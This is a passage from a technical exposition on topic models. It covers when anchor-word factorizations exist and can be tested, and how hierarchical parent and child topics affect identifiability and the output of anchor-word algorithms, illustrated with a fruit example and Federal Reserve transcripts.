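With more topics and no known hierarchy, we need a way to check for an anchor-word factorization using only P. Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Let V be the number of words and K the number of topics. An anchor-word factorization with K topics exists if and only if there is a V × V matrix C that satisfies the following conditions:

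1. None of the entries is negative, and multiplying the table of the words' points by C returns the same table.
2. Every diagonal entry is at most 1, and the diagonal entries add up to K.
3. No entry is larger than the diagonal entry in its column.

Each row of C expresses one word's point as a weighted average of all the words' points, possibly including its own. The diagonal entry is the weight on the word's own point. By the third condition, a word's weight in any other row can't exceed its weight in its own row. All of these conditions are linear, so linear programming can determine whether a suitable C exists.

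The proof works by counting corners. A corner can't be an average of other points, so a word at a corner can only be an average of words at that same corner. The weights in that average add up to 1, and each is at most the corresponding diagonal entry, so the diagonal entries for the words at each corner add up to at least 1. A corpus with L corners therefore needs a diagonal total of at least L, which is impossible if L is greater than K. If there are only K corners, we can choose one word at each as an anchor.

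In the proportional example, the recipes for "fruit" and "ripe" can each be half "fruit" and half "ripe", while the recipes for "cider" and "peel" each contain only the word itself. The diagonal entries are then 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, as required for three topics. With the changed proportions, every word's recipe must contain only that word, so the diagonal entries add up to 4.

Bittorf and colleagues originally used these conditions to find anchor-word factorizations quickly, and they proved that their method succeeds whenever one exists. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues added the converse, so if no suitable C exists, the corpus has no such factorization. They also point out that some matrices almost certainly have no separable factorization. If every matrix had one, the polynomial-time algorithms for finding it would solve the NP-hard general problem, and P would equal NP, which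 most computer scientists believe is false.

Two topics are an exception, because an anchor-word factorization always exists. Subtract as much of the second topic from the first as possible without making any probability negative, do the same with the roles reversed, and rescale. Each subtraction brings at least one word to zero in one topic, and this word becomes an anchor for the other. The blended sport and finance topics show how this works:

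| Word | First blend | Second blend | First blend after subtraction | Second blend after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Nasdaq | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.8 |
| points | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

We can subtract at most one third of the other topic in either direction, and doing so gives the original sport and finance topics. A parent with a single child therefore has a factorization with anchor words no matter how the child changes the proportions of the parent's words.

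For more than two topics, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues checked how often random matrices meet the criterion. They drew 100 pairs of topic and weight matrices for each combination of sizes, with 1,000 documents each. They drew the topics from a Dirichlet distribution that makes every set of word probabilities equally likely. With three topics, an anchor-word factorization existed in 31% of cases with a four-word vocabulary, 2% with ten words, and none with 50 or more. With five or six topics and at least ten words, no such factorization existed in any case.

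The simulation result is consistent with the theorem of Ding and colleagues on approximate separability, because the simulation tests for an exact factorization, which requires exactly K corners. A large vocabulary makes extra corners likely, so random corpora can be very close to having anchor words and still almost never have an exact anchor-word factorization.

### Testing for anchor words in real text

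In a real corpus, sampling noise moves every word's point a little, so the criterion would almost always fail if we applied it directly to observed word frequencies. We need a statistical test to determine whether the failure is larger than noise could explain.

Such a test is possible because small changes in P do not always restore anchor words. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues explain this using a case with four words and three topics. Each document is a point in a tetrahedron whose vertices are the words, and the three topics span a plane through it. If the plane separates one vertex from the other three, an anchor-word factorization exists. If it leaves two vertices on each side, none exists, and tilting the plane slightly does not move any vertex to the other side. In the example with changed proportions, "fruit" and "peel" are on one side of the plane, and "ripe" and "cider" are on the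 other.

Their test statistic is the smallest distance between the observed table of points and the same table multiplied by C, over all matrices C that satisfy the conditions on the entries and the diagonal. It would be zero for a corpus with anchor words and no noise. To decide how large a value to allow, they proceed as follows:

1. They fit a topic model that assumes anchor words.
2. They simulate new documents from the fitted model, with the same lengths as the real ones.
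3. For each simulated corpus, they calculate an upper bound on the statistic that noise alone could produce.
4. They reject anchor words at the 5% level if the statistic for the real corpus exceeds the 95th percentile of these bounds.

Using an upper bound makes the test cautious. When Freyaldenhoven and colleagues simulated corpora that had anchor words, the test rejected them 0% to 4% of the time.

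The test can't detect every topic matrix that lacks anchor words. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues prove that if the documents also have an anchor-word factorization, a valid 5% test rejects with probability at most 5%, whatever topics generated the documents, because the distribution of the data depends only on P. Proportional inheritance is such a case, so the test couldn't detect it with any amount of text.

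The test can also miss corpora that have no anchor-word factorization. The table shows how often it rejected in simulations with 1,000 documents of 10,000 words each, where the topics were drawn as before and almost never allowed one:

| Topics | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 47% | 3% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
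| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

For a fixed number of topics, rejection becomes rarer as the vocabulary grows. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the effect Ding and colleagues described. Noise in the word frequencies may also contribute, because a larger vocabulary spreads the same amount of text over more words.

### Anchor words in Federal Reserve transcripts

Freyaldenhoven and colleagues applied the test to transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US monetary policy, from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman (August 1987 to January 2006). They divided each meeting into a discussion of economic conditions and a discussion of policy strategy, then analysed the two parts as separate corpora.

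| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 148 | 148 |
| Terms in the vocabulary | 200 | 150 |
| Average length, counting only those terms | 2,309 | 853 |
| Estimated number of topics | 4 | 5 |
| Test statistic | 0.4938 | 0.6401 |
| Critical value at the 5% level | 0.6310 | 0.6038 |
| Anchor words rejected? | No | Yes |

The fitted topics look consistent with these results. In the economic discussion, one topic has "foreign" as its anchor word, and its most frequent words include "export", "dollar" and "import". Its share falls close to zero from 1992 to 1996, between the Gulf War and the Asian financial crisis. The share of a topic anchored partly by "uncertainty" rises around events such as the 1987 stock market crash and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

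The topics in the policy discussion are harder to tell apart. The topics anchored by "sentence" and "announce" both concern how the committee communicates its decisions. The topic anchored by "target" and "range" and the one anchored by "basis point" both seem to concern the committee's target for interest rates. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues say it isn't clear why the model separates the communication topics, and they make a similar point about the interest-rate pair. One could read each pair as two children of a broader topic, but the researchers did not investigate whether the topics form a hierarchy.

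The failure to reject anchor words in the economic discussion is weak evidence that they exist. In the simulation with four topics and 150 words, the test rejected only 3% of the time, even with far more text than the transcripts contain. But the real topics might be easier to distinguish from topics with anchor words than the simulated ones were. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues found that random matrices tend to be further from having an anchor-word factorization when drawn from a distribution that concentrates probability on fewer words. When they used such a distribution in simulations that matched the size of the policy discussion, the test rejected anchor words in 71.2% of cases where none existed and 3.7% of cases where they did. They report no equivalent simulation for the economic discussion.

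The rejection for the policy discussion is more informative, but it does not show that the discussion's topics are nested. Topics that overlap without a hierarchy can also produce too many corners, as the random matrices did. A hierarchy with proportional inheritance would not produce this rejection, as long as each topic contributes some words of its own. If the topics are nested, the result suggests that child topics change the proportions of the words they inherit, or that another part of the topic matrix causes the rejection. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether an anchor-word method suits a corpus, but not for deciding whether the corpus has a topic hierarchy.

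The result also depends on the number of topics. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues estimated this number with the method from Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp's *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (2018), which assumes that every topic has an anchor word. This assumption does not invalidate the test in principle, because if anchor words exist, the method finds the right number of topics given enough data and some further conditions, so false rejections stay rare. With only 148 short documents, however, the method could underestimate the number. For example, a corpus generated by eight topics with anchor words has eight corners and could fail a test that allows only five. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues also describe a safer procedure, which rejects anchor words only if the test rejects them for every number of topics up to a chosen limit, but their reported result uses the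 single estimate of five.

Two further problems could produce a rejection even without a hierarchy, though neither shows that this rejection is wrong. First, the vocabulary contains only 150 terms, selected mainly by a score that favours words that are frequent in some documents but not spread across all of them. A parent topic's only anchor might be a rare word like "pomology", and removing it could turn a corpus with anchor words into one without them. Second, the test assumes that the words in a document are independent draws. Speakers in a meeting tend to repeat one another's words, and this extra variation might push the statistic above the critical value, which comes from simulated independent draws.

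### Imposing anchor words that do not exist

An incorrect assumption of anchor words can lead to unstable topics. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues demonstrate this with four words and three topics, which we can read as a parent that passes one of its two words to each child. With labels from the fruit example, which are not in their paper, the topics are:

| Word | Fruit | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
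| fruit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ripe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cider | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| peel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Apple leaves out "fruit" and banana leaves out "ripe", so no single word has the lowest ratio in both children, and there are again four corners. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues simulated 1,000 corpora, each with three single-topic documents of 10,000 words. They then applied the practical anchor-word algorithm of Arora and colleagues, with the number of topics correctly set to three.

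The algorithm always chose "cider" and "peel" as anchor words. For the third anchor, it chose "fruit" in 48% of the corpora and "ripe" in 52%. Whenever it chose "ripe", it recovered banana correctly but reduced apple to "cider" alone, and it gave the fruit topic about one third "fruit" and two thirds "ripe". Choosing "fruit" reversed this pattern, so apple was correct and banana contained only "peel". Each run therefore got one of the three topics right, and sampling noise determined which one. Two other anchor-word methods gave inconsistent results on the same data and often returned errors.

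This is an extreme case with only four words, and the two possible third anchors are equally good by design. In a larger corpus, one candidate may be clearly better than the rest, so the output would be stable but not necessarily correct. Repeating the analysis on different samples of the documents could reveal this instability, but consistent results would not establish that anchor words exist.

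If a test rejects anchor words, one alternative is to report a range of answers instead of a single one. Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024), in *Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis*, choose a quantity of interest and find its smallest and largest values over all the nonnegative factorizations of the documents. They use this approach to revisit how greater transparency affected the Federal Reserve's policy discussions. For the proportional fruit corpus, the range for the share of apple in the example document would include both 0.3 and 0.6, because the share depends on whether we count inherited words as part of apple. An anchor-word factorization makes this choice implicitly.

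## When the parent topic always appears with its children

A parent topic can have its own anchor word and still be impossible to recover if documents always combine it with its children in a fixed proportion. In the version of the fruit example where the topics share no words, the fruit topic gives probability 0.5 each to "fruit" and "ripe", the apple topic contains only "cider", and the banana topic contains only "peel". Suppose half of the documents are an even mix of fruit and apple, and the other half are an even mix of fruit and banana. Then "fruit" and "ripe" each have probability 0.25 in every document.

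The full apple and full banana topics from the proportional example are enough to describe this corpus, and each document contains only one of them. The word probabilities do not show whether there was a separate fruit topic.

Such a corpus arises naturally when nobody writes about fruit in general. If every document is a mixture of full apple and full banana with λ = 0.5, rewriting the documents in terms of remainder topics gives fruit a share of exactly 0.5 in each one. Fruit then has an anchor word, but the documents contain too little information to find it.

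### Two topic matrices for the same documents

Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with three topics, where topic 3's weight is always the average of the weights of topics 1 and 2. They compare two topic matrices that differ in only one word. The word belongs entirely to topic 3 in one matrix, and has a value of 0.5 in each of topics 1 and 2 in the other. Because of the averaging, both matrices give the word the same frequency in each document. Both are also separable, so requiring anchor words does not help us choose between them.

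Topic 3 in their example is more like a parent topic than it might seem, because it has the same share in every document. The weights in each document must add up to 1, so if topic 3's weight is the average of the other two, it must be 1/3.

We can build a complete example for the half-and-half fruit documents by adding the word "sweet" and adjusting the probabilities:

| Word | Fruit (matrix 1) | Apple (matrix 1) | Banana (matrix 1) | Fruit (matrix 2) | Apple (matrix 2) | Banana (matrix 2) |
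|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ripe | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sweet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| cider | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| peel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both matrices give "fruit", "ripe" and "sweet" a probability of 0.25 each in every document, and the remaining 0.25 goes to "cider" or "peel". But "ripe" is an anchor word for fruit only in matrix 1, and "sweet" only in matrix 2.

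Even if we knew the exact topic shares of every document, we still couldn't choose between the two cases, because the shares are the same in both. *Optimal estimation of sparse topic models* (2020) requires topics not to be too correlated, and notes that one would expect this requirement even if the shares were known. It compares the shares to the explanatory variables in a regression, where more data won't separate the effects of two variables that always move together.

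### The simplicial condition

Ding and colleagues use a normalized co-occurrence table, with one row and one column per topic, to describe how topics occur together. Each entry is the average, over all documents, of the product of the two topics' shares, divided by the product of their average shares. An entry of 0 means the two topics never appear in the same document. An entry of 1 means their shares are uncorrelated or, on the diagonal, that the topic's share never varies.

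In the half-and-half corpus, the average share is 0.5 for fruit and 0.25 for each child. The product of the fruit and apple shares is 0.25 in half of the documents and zero in the rest, so it averages 0.125. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.25 gives 1. The full table is:

| | Fruit | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Fruit's row is the average of the other two. This violates the simplicial condition, which requires every row to be at least some fixed distance γ > 0 from the convex hull of the others. Fruit's anchor words then lie on the line between "cider" and "peel" instead of at a corner of their own, so an algorithm that looks for three corners chooses the third based only on noise.

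For a separable topic matrix, the simplicial condition is necessary and sufficient for finding all the anchor words of all the topics as the number of documents grows. Ding, Ishwar and colleagues (2013), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Novel Word Detection in Separable Topic Models*, first proved that it is necessary. Their argument works as follows:

1. Suppose that one topic's row is a weighted average of the other rows. In each document, divide every topic's share by its average share. Then subtract the same weighted average of the other topics' values from the first topic's value.
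2. The average square of this difference can be computed from the table, and it is zero because the rows cancel. A square can't be negative, so the difference is zero in practically every document.
3. We can therefore construct two words that have the same probability in every document, although only one of them is an anchor word.
4. Exchanging the two words gives another separable topic matrix that fits the same documents, as with "ripe" and "sweet".

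No algorithm can tell the two matrices apart, because they produce exactly the same distribution of text. Ding and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient by giving an algorithm that finds all the anchor words whenever it holds.

### Affine independence and full rank

The rest of the topic matrix can be recovered from the anchor words only if each remaining word's point is a weighted average of the corners in just one way. This requires affine independence, meaning that no row of the co-occurrence table equals a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. Ding and colleagues prove that affine independence is necessary and sufficient for estimating a separable topic matrix. The proof that it is necessary assumes at least two more words than topics.

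They give a table with four topics that is simplicial but not affinely independent. With its entries doubled, it describes a corpus in which every document is half about apple or banana and half in the style of a recipe or a review, with all four combinations equally common:

| | Apple | Banana | Recipe | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
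| Review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The labels are not in the paper. All four topics are corners, so we can find their anchor words. But the average of the apple and banana rows equals the average of the recipe and review rows, so a word with the same probability in every document could belong equally to the two fruit topics or to the two style topics. The torso in Donoho and Stodden's stick-figure images is ambiguous in the same way.

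Some earlier methods assume that the co-occurrence table has full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others with any weights at all. Ding and colleagues prove that full rank implies affine independence, which in turn implies the simplicial condition. They also say that a table can be affinely independent without having full rank, and give this example:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
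|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Topic 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

However, no collection of documents can produce this table. If we multiply each entry in a row by the average share of its column's topic and add up the results, we must get 1, because the topic shares in every document add up to 1. Topic 3's row is the sum of the first two rows, so if those rows each give 1, it gives 2.

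The same fact shows that affine independence and full rank are equivalent for topic shares. If a combination of the rows equals zero and its coefficients are not all 0, the coefficients must sum to 0, because the calculation gives 1 for every row. The rows are therefore affinely dependent as well. This follows directly from the definitions and does not affect the theorems of Ding and colleagues, but it makes their condition for estimating topics equivalent to the requirement of Ke and colleagues that the weight matrix have full rank.

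### Documents about the parent alone

Adding documents that are only about fruit makes the fruit topic recoverable. Suppose that a third of the documents are entirely about fruit, a third are half fruit and half apple, and a third are half fruit and half banana. The average share is now 2/3 for fruit and 1/6 for each child, and the table becomes:

| | Fruit | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
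| Apple | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Banana | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |

Any average of the apple and banana rows starts with 0.75, but fruit's row starts with 1.125, so fruit is a corner again. "Ripe" and "sweet" are no longer interchangeable either. If "ripe" belongs to fruit, its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in the fruit-only documents, while "sweet" disappears from them.

There are other ways to achieve this besides parent-only documents. Suppose that each document uses the parent and at most one of its children, and call the documents that use a given child a branch. If fruit's share in the apple branch is always s, apple's share there is 1 − s, so fruit's share is s/(1 − s) times apple's. If fruit's share is also constant in the banana branch, possibly with a different value of s, then fruit's shares across the corpus are a fixed combination of its children's shares, and its row in the co-occurrence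 table is an average of theirs.

The converse follows from Ding and colleagues' proof. If fruit's row is an average of its children's rows, its share in every document must be a fixed combination of their shares. In the apple branch, only apple contributes to this combination, so the ratio of fruit to apple can't change. No document can be about fruit alone, because the children's shares would all be zero, which would make fruit's share zero too. A parent with two or more children is therefore hidden exactly when its share is constant within each branch and no document is about the parent alone.

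The parent's share can differ between branches without making the parent a corner. If fruit makes up 30% of every apple document and 60% of every banana document, with equally many of each, fruit's row is one third of apple's row plus two thirds of banana's. Fruit becomes a corner if its share varies among the documents of one branch, even if it is constant in the other. Under these assumptions the table then also has full rank, so the whole topic matrix can be recovered if it is separable.

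More generally, when documents mix several children, the parent is hidden if one fixed formula gives its share from its children's shares in every document. For example, if every document is 50% fruit and divides the rest between apple and banana in any proportion, fruit's share always equals the sum of the apple and banana shares.

In a deeper tree, variation within a branch may not be enough. Suppose food is the parent of fruit and vegetables, each of which has two children, and each document follows one path from food to a leaf. If the three topics on the path always have equal shares, only the four leaves are corners, out of seven topics. If the shares vary but food's share always equals that of the middle topic on the path, fruit and vegetables can become corners. Food still can't, because its share is always the sum of theirs.

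hLDA draws the topic shares along a document's path at random, so a parent's share normally varies and the parent isn't hidden. A parent is more likely to be hidden when documents follow a template, such as product pages that all contain the same amount of general text. Features in language-model activations have a similar problem if a parent feature is active only alongside its children, at a fixed strength relative to theirs.

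### When the parent's share barely varies

Exactly constant shares are probably rare in real writing, but nearly constant shares also cause trouble. We can calculate how far a parent is from being hidden in a simple case. Suppose that a parent has C equally common children, that its share varies in the same way in each branch, and that its average share is m with variance v. Any parent-only documents can be divided equally among the branches. From the definition of the co-occurrence table, the distance between the parent's row and the convex hull of its children's rows is

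v / (m(1−m)) × √(1/m² + C/(1−m)²).

This distance is proportional to the variance. Here are some examples with two children:

| Fruit's share of each document | Variance | Distance from the children's hull | Random directions in which fruit is furthest out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 99% of cases replaced by 0.5 (1% fruit-only) | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
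| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 1 in 10% of documents, otherwise 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 1 in a third of documents, otherwise 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.13 | 16% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.083 | 1.15 | 17% |

The last column shows how often each word's point is the furthest out in a randomly chosen direction, a measure taken from the algorithm of Ding and colleagues. Points inside the hull are never furthest out, and a point that barely sticks out rarely is. The percentages are for three words, one anchor per topic, with no sampling noise. Ding and colleagues use 150 directions per topic in their experiments, or 450 for three topics, so a fruit anchor with a score of 0.8% would be furthest out in only three or four of them.

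Sampling noise can easily overwhelm such a small difference. In the 2012 analysis by Arora and colleagues, the noise in each word's point must be less than 1/100 of γ, which in their version measures how far each topic's point is from the hull of the others. Their algorithm then selects "almost anchor words", which have a small contribution from other topics, at most proportional to the noise divided by γ. Noise typically shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so if γ is halved, keeping this ratio the same takes about four times as many documents.

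The guarantee for the whole topic matrix depends on 1/γ² in the same way, but here γ measures how close the topic co-occurrence table is to losing rank. For the hierarchy above, this γ is at most v/(m(1−m)), so it also shrinks with the variance. If fruit's share alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance falls to a quarter, and the guarantee requires about 16 times as many documents. Ding and colleagues' bound grows about 256-fold for finding the anchor words, and about 16-fold for estimating the topics once those words are known.

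These bounds give a number of documents that is guaranteed to be enough, though fewer may be enough in practice. The New York Times collection has 300,000 articles, but the bound of Ding and colleagues for estimating its topics includes a factor of over 500 billion before any other terms. The absolute numbers are therefore of little practical use. The growth rates are more informative, although the 256-fold increase may partly result from the method of proof.

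The parent's anchor words are also hard to tell apart from words that its children share. *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* points out that, without further assumptions, noise makes an anchor word indistinguishable from a non-anchor word very close to it. A word that is equally common in the apple and banana topics is at the midpoint of the line between them. When fruit's share barely varies, its anchor words are almost at that midpoint too.

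Tests on standard simulated corpora may not reveal any of this. LDA draws each document's topic shares from a Dirichlet distribution. Arora and colleagues prove that γ is then at least 1/(2(α₀+1)), where α₀ is the sum of the distribution's parameters. A large α₀ means shares vary little between documents. Ding and colleagues simulate articles with 100 topics and a parameter of 0.03 for each, so α₀ is only 3 and γ is at least 1/8. Good results on such data are weak evidence of how a method will perform on a corpus where a parent topic always accompanies its children.

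Arora and colleagues explicitly allow topics to be correlated. When γ is positive, their guarantee also covers the Pachinko allocation model, which arranges topics in a hierarchy or a more general network. A parent can occur in every document that uses its children and still be recoverable if its share varies enough. Adding a few general articles to a corpus can therefore be valuable. In the table, making 1% of the documents fruit-only helps about as much as varying fruit's share between 0.45 and 0.55 in all of them.

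## What anchor-word algorithms return on a nested corpus

This section traces the practical algorithm of Arora and colleagues (2013) on small versions of the fruit corpus to show what an anchor-word method does with parent and child topics. Later work on choosing anchor words mostly uses this algorithm as the baseline to improve on.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm takes a collection of documents and a number of topics K, and works as follows:

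1. Count pairs of words. For each document, take all ordered pairs of different word positions and work out the fraction made up of word i followed by word j. Averaging over documents gives a table Q with one row and one column per word. With enough documents, Q = ARAᵀ, where R gives the probability that two words from the same document come from each pair of topics.
2. Divide each row of Q by its sum. The row for "cider" then gives the probability of each other word, given that the first word is "cider". These rows are the words' points.
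3. Choose the anchor words greedily. Start with the point farthest from zero, then repeatedly add the point farthest from the span of those already chosen (all their combinations, with positive or negative weights). After choosing K words, remove each one in turn and replace it with the word farthest from the span of the rest.
4. Write every remaining word's point as a weighted average of the anchors' points, or as close to one as possible. The weights estimate the probability that the word came from each topic.
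5. Apply Bayes' rule to turn these weights into the topic matrix, as in the sport and finance example, then solve for R.

Arora and colleagues designed steps 3 and 4 to replace two parts of their earlier method. That method found the anchors by solving a linear program for every word, which was too slow. It then recovered the topics by inverting a matrix built only from the anchors' rows, which could produce negative probabilities.

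### What the guarantee covers

If the topic matrix is separable, the algorithm recovers every entry of A to within an error of ε, provided the number of documents is at least a constant times the larger of

aK³ log V / (Dε(γp)⁶) and (aK)³ log V / (Dε³(γp)⁴).

Here V is the vocabulary size, D is the document length, and a is the ratio between the average shares of the most and least common topics. As before, p is the smallest probability that an anchor word has in its own topic, and γ measures how far the topics' co-occurrence table is from losing rank.

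Halving γ multiplies the first term by 64, just as halving p does. The 2012 guarantee depends on γ only through 1/γ², so the faster algorithm has a weaker guarantee for strongly correlated topics. Narrowing the range of fruit's share from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55, as in the earlier example, multiplies the first term by about 4,096, compared with 16 under the 2012 guarantee.

The theorem applies to whichever topics have anchor words, and these may not be the topics a person had in mind. Under proportional inheritance, the topics with anchor words are the parent and the remainder topics.

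A separate guarantee covers the choice of anchors. It requires the noise in each word's point to be less than γ³/(20K), where γ now stands for the smallest distance from any corner to the convex hull of the others. The first example below has three topics and a γ of 0.25, so the limit is about 0.00026. A rough calculation suggests that each word would need about ten million independent pairs to reach that accuracy. The bound is very cautious, since a few hundred pairs would usually be enough to distinguish corners that are 0.25 apart.

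### Proportional inheritance

The four traces below are direct calculations from the published algorithm, not published experiments. They assume unlimited data, so sampling noise matters only when two choices are equally good.

Start with the proportional example, where apple and banana each take half their probability from fruit. Suppose each document is about a single topic, and the three topics are equally common. The normalized rows are:

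| First word | fruit | ripe | cider | peel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| ripe | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| cider | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| peel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Cider" and "peel" are both 0.61 from the origin. The algorithm picks one of them first and the other second. "Fruit" and "ripe" are at the same point, 0.25 from the span of "cider" and "peel", so either can be the third anchor. The choice makes no difference, because the word not chosen gets a weight of 1 on the same topic.

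Bayes' rule gives a fruit topic with probability 0.5 for both "fruit" and "ripe", an apple topic containing only "cider", and a banana topic containing only "peel". The algorithm therefore recovers the parent correctly but returns the children as remainder topics. The fruit topic accounts for two thirds of all words, although it generated only one third of the documents.

The nesting no longer appears in the topic matrix, but it does appear in R. Each document originally had one topic, but in the output the apple topic appears in documents with the fruit topic and never with the banana topic. Anyone looking for a hierarchy in the output should therefore check which topics occur together as well as which words they share.

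The parent's anchor is chosen last, and it becomes easier to miss as the children inherit more. In this example, its distance from the line between "cider" and "peel" is (1−λ)/(1+2λ), which is 0.75 when λ is 0.1, 0.25 when λ is 0.5, and 0.04 when λ is 0.9.

### Children that change the proportions

Now let apple give "fruit" 0.3 and "ripe" 0.2, and let banana give them 0.2 and 0.3. There are four corners, but the algorithm can choose only three anchors. It chooses "cider" and "peel" first, as before. "Fruit" and "ripe" are now at different points, each 0.25 from the span of the first two, so the third choice depends on noise.

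Suppose it picks "fruit". The point for "ripe" then lies slightly outside the triangle formed by the anchors, and the nearest point inside puts a weight of 0.87 on "fruit" and 0.13 on "peel". The algorithm returns these topics:

| Word | Anchored by "fruit" | Anchored by "cider" | Anchored by "peel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| ripe | 0.47 | 0 | 0.21 |
| cider | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| peel | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

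The parent is close to correct, but the banana topic has kept some general vocabulary while the apple topic has lost all of it. If noise had favoured "ripe", the reverse would have happened, and the parent would still have been close. In the more extreme example that Freyaldenhoven and colleagues simulated, each run recovered one of the three topics correctly, whereas here none is exactly right.

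Requesting a fourth topic does not help. The original topic matrix has rank three, so the first three anchors span every word's point. All remaining distances from that span are zero, and only noise can select a fourth word. One remaining clue is that the point for "ripe" is 0.04 from the nearest weighted average of the anchors, whereas every point fits exactly under proportional inheritance. But this gap is visible only if sampling noise is smaller.

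### A parent that averages its children

If fruit is the average of full apple and full banana, every entry in its column is 0.25. With the same mix of single-topic documents, "cider" and "peel" are the only corners, and "fruit" and "ripe" lie halfway between them.

When set to find two topics, the algorithm returns full apple and full banana exactly. This is one of the few cases in which it returns children with their inherited vocabulary, because those words have no separate topic.

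If three topics are requested, the algorithm has to pick a third anchor from words that are not corners, and noise determines which one it picks. Suppose it picks "ripe". The word "fruit" could then belong entirely to the new topic, or half to apple and half to banana, or anything in between, since all of these fit the data equally well. In every case, the new topic can't be the intended parent because it contains no "cider" or "peel", each of which belongs wholly to the topic it anchors.

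### A parent with a constant share

In the last case, fruit has its own words, but every document is half fruit and half either apple or banana, with the two kinds of document equally common. "Cider" and "peel" are again corners, and "fruit" and "ripe" are halfway between them.

If we request two topics, the algorithm returns full apple and full banana, as in the previous case, even though the parent was redundant in one corpus and contributed half of every document in the other. If we request three, the last anchor again depends on noise. The algorithm could find the fruit topic by luck, if it puts "fruit" and "ripe" together, but nothing in the data favours that result.

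The distances at which the algorithm finds successive anchors summarize how these cases differ:

| Corpus | First anchor | Second anchor | Third anchor | Topics returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional inheritance | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.25 | Parent and remainder topics |
| Changed proportions | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.25 | Approximate parent, one child keeps some general words |
| Parent averages its children | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0 | Full child topics if two requested |
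| Constant parent share | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0 | Full child topics if two requested |

A third distance near zero suggests that K is too large for the data. But the distances are nearly the same for the first two corpora, and only one of those has an anchor-word factorization.

### Experiments with known topics

Arora and colleagues tested their algorithm on documents generated from known topics. They fitted LDA with 100 topics to 295,000 New York Times articles and, separately, to 1,100 abstracts from the NIPS conference. They then generated new documents from the fitted topics, 300 words long for the newspaper and 70 for the abstracts, drawing each document's topic shares from a Dirichlet distribution. The generated documents have realistic vocabularies, but the fitted topics were not guaranteed to have anchor words. In a later account, Arora and colleagues report that about 80% of the topics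 had them.

The error for each recovered topic is the sum of the absolute differences between its word probabilities and those of the true topic matched to it. This is 0 for identical topics and 2 for topics with no words in common. The experiments compared the new algorithm with the older inversion method and Gibbs sampling, a standard way of fitting LDA by repeated random simulation.

| Condition | Older inversion method | New algorithm |
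|---|---|---|
| Newspaper topics, 50,000 to 2 million documents | Poor throughout | Good, and better with more documents |
| Unlimited data, original topics | Error above zero | Error above zero |
| Unlimited data, one artificial anchor per topic | Zero | Close to zero |
| Finite data, topics correlated in groups | Much worse than without correlation | Error rises with correlation, falls with more documents |

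The new algorithm did better than Gibbs sampling on the larger newspaper corpora but worse on the smaller ones. On the corpora modelled on conference abstracts, it did poorly with the fewest documents but was comparable to or better than Gibbs sampling after 40,000 documents.

With unlimited data, the exact co-occurrence table replaces the sampled one and removes all the noise, yet some error remains. Arora and colleagues then added an invented word to each topic, gave it the same probability as that topic's most common word, and rescaled the topic's probabilities to sum to 1. The error disappeared for the older method and nearly disappeared for the new one, which stops its optimization slightly early. The missing anchors therefore explain the remaining error, although an invented word this common is a much easier anchor to find in finite data than a real word like "pomology".

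These results are only partly relevant to nested topics. About a fifth of the fitted topics lacked an anchor, and the algorithm still performed reasonably well. But in a hierarchy, the topics without anchors are mostly the parents, so a low average error could hide a consistent failure to find general topics. The error measure also counts a valid alternative as an error. Under proportional inheritance, a child's remainder topic differs from its full topic by 2λ, or 1 when λ is 0.5, even though both describe the documents perfectly.

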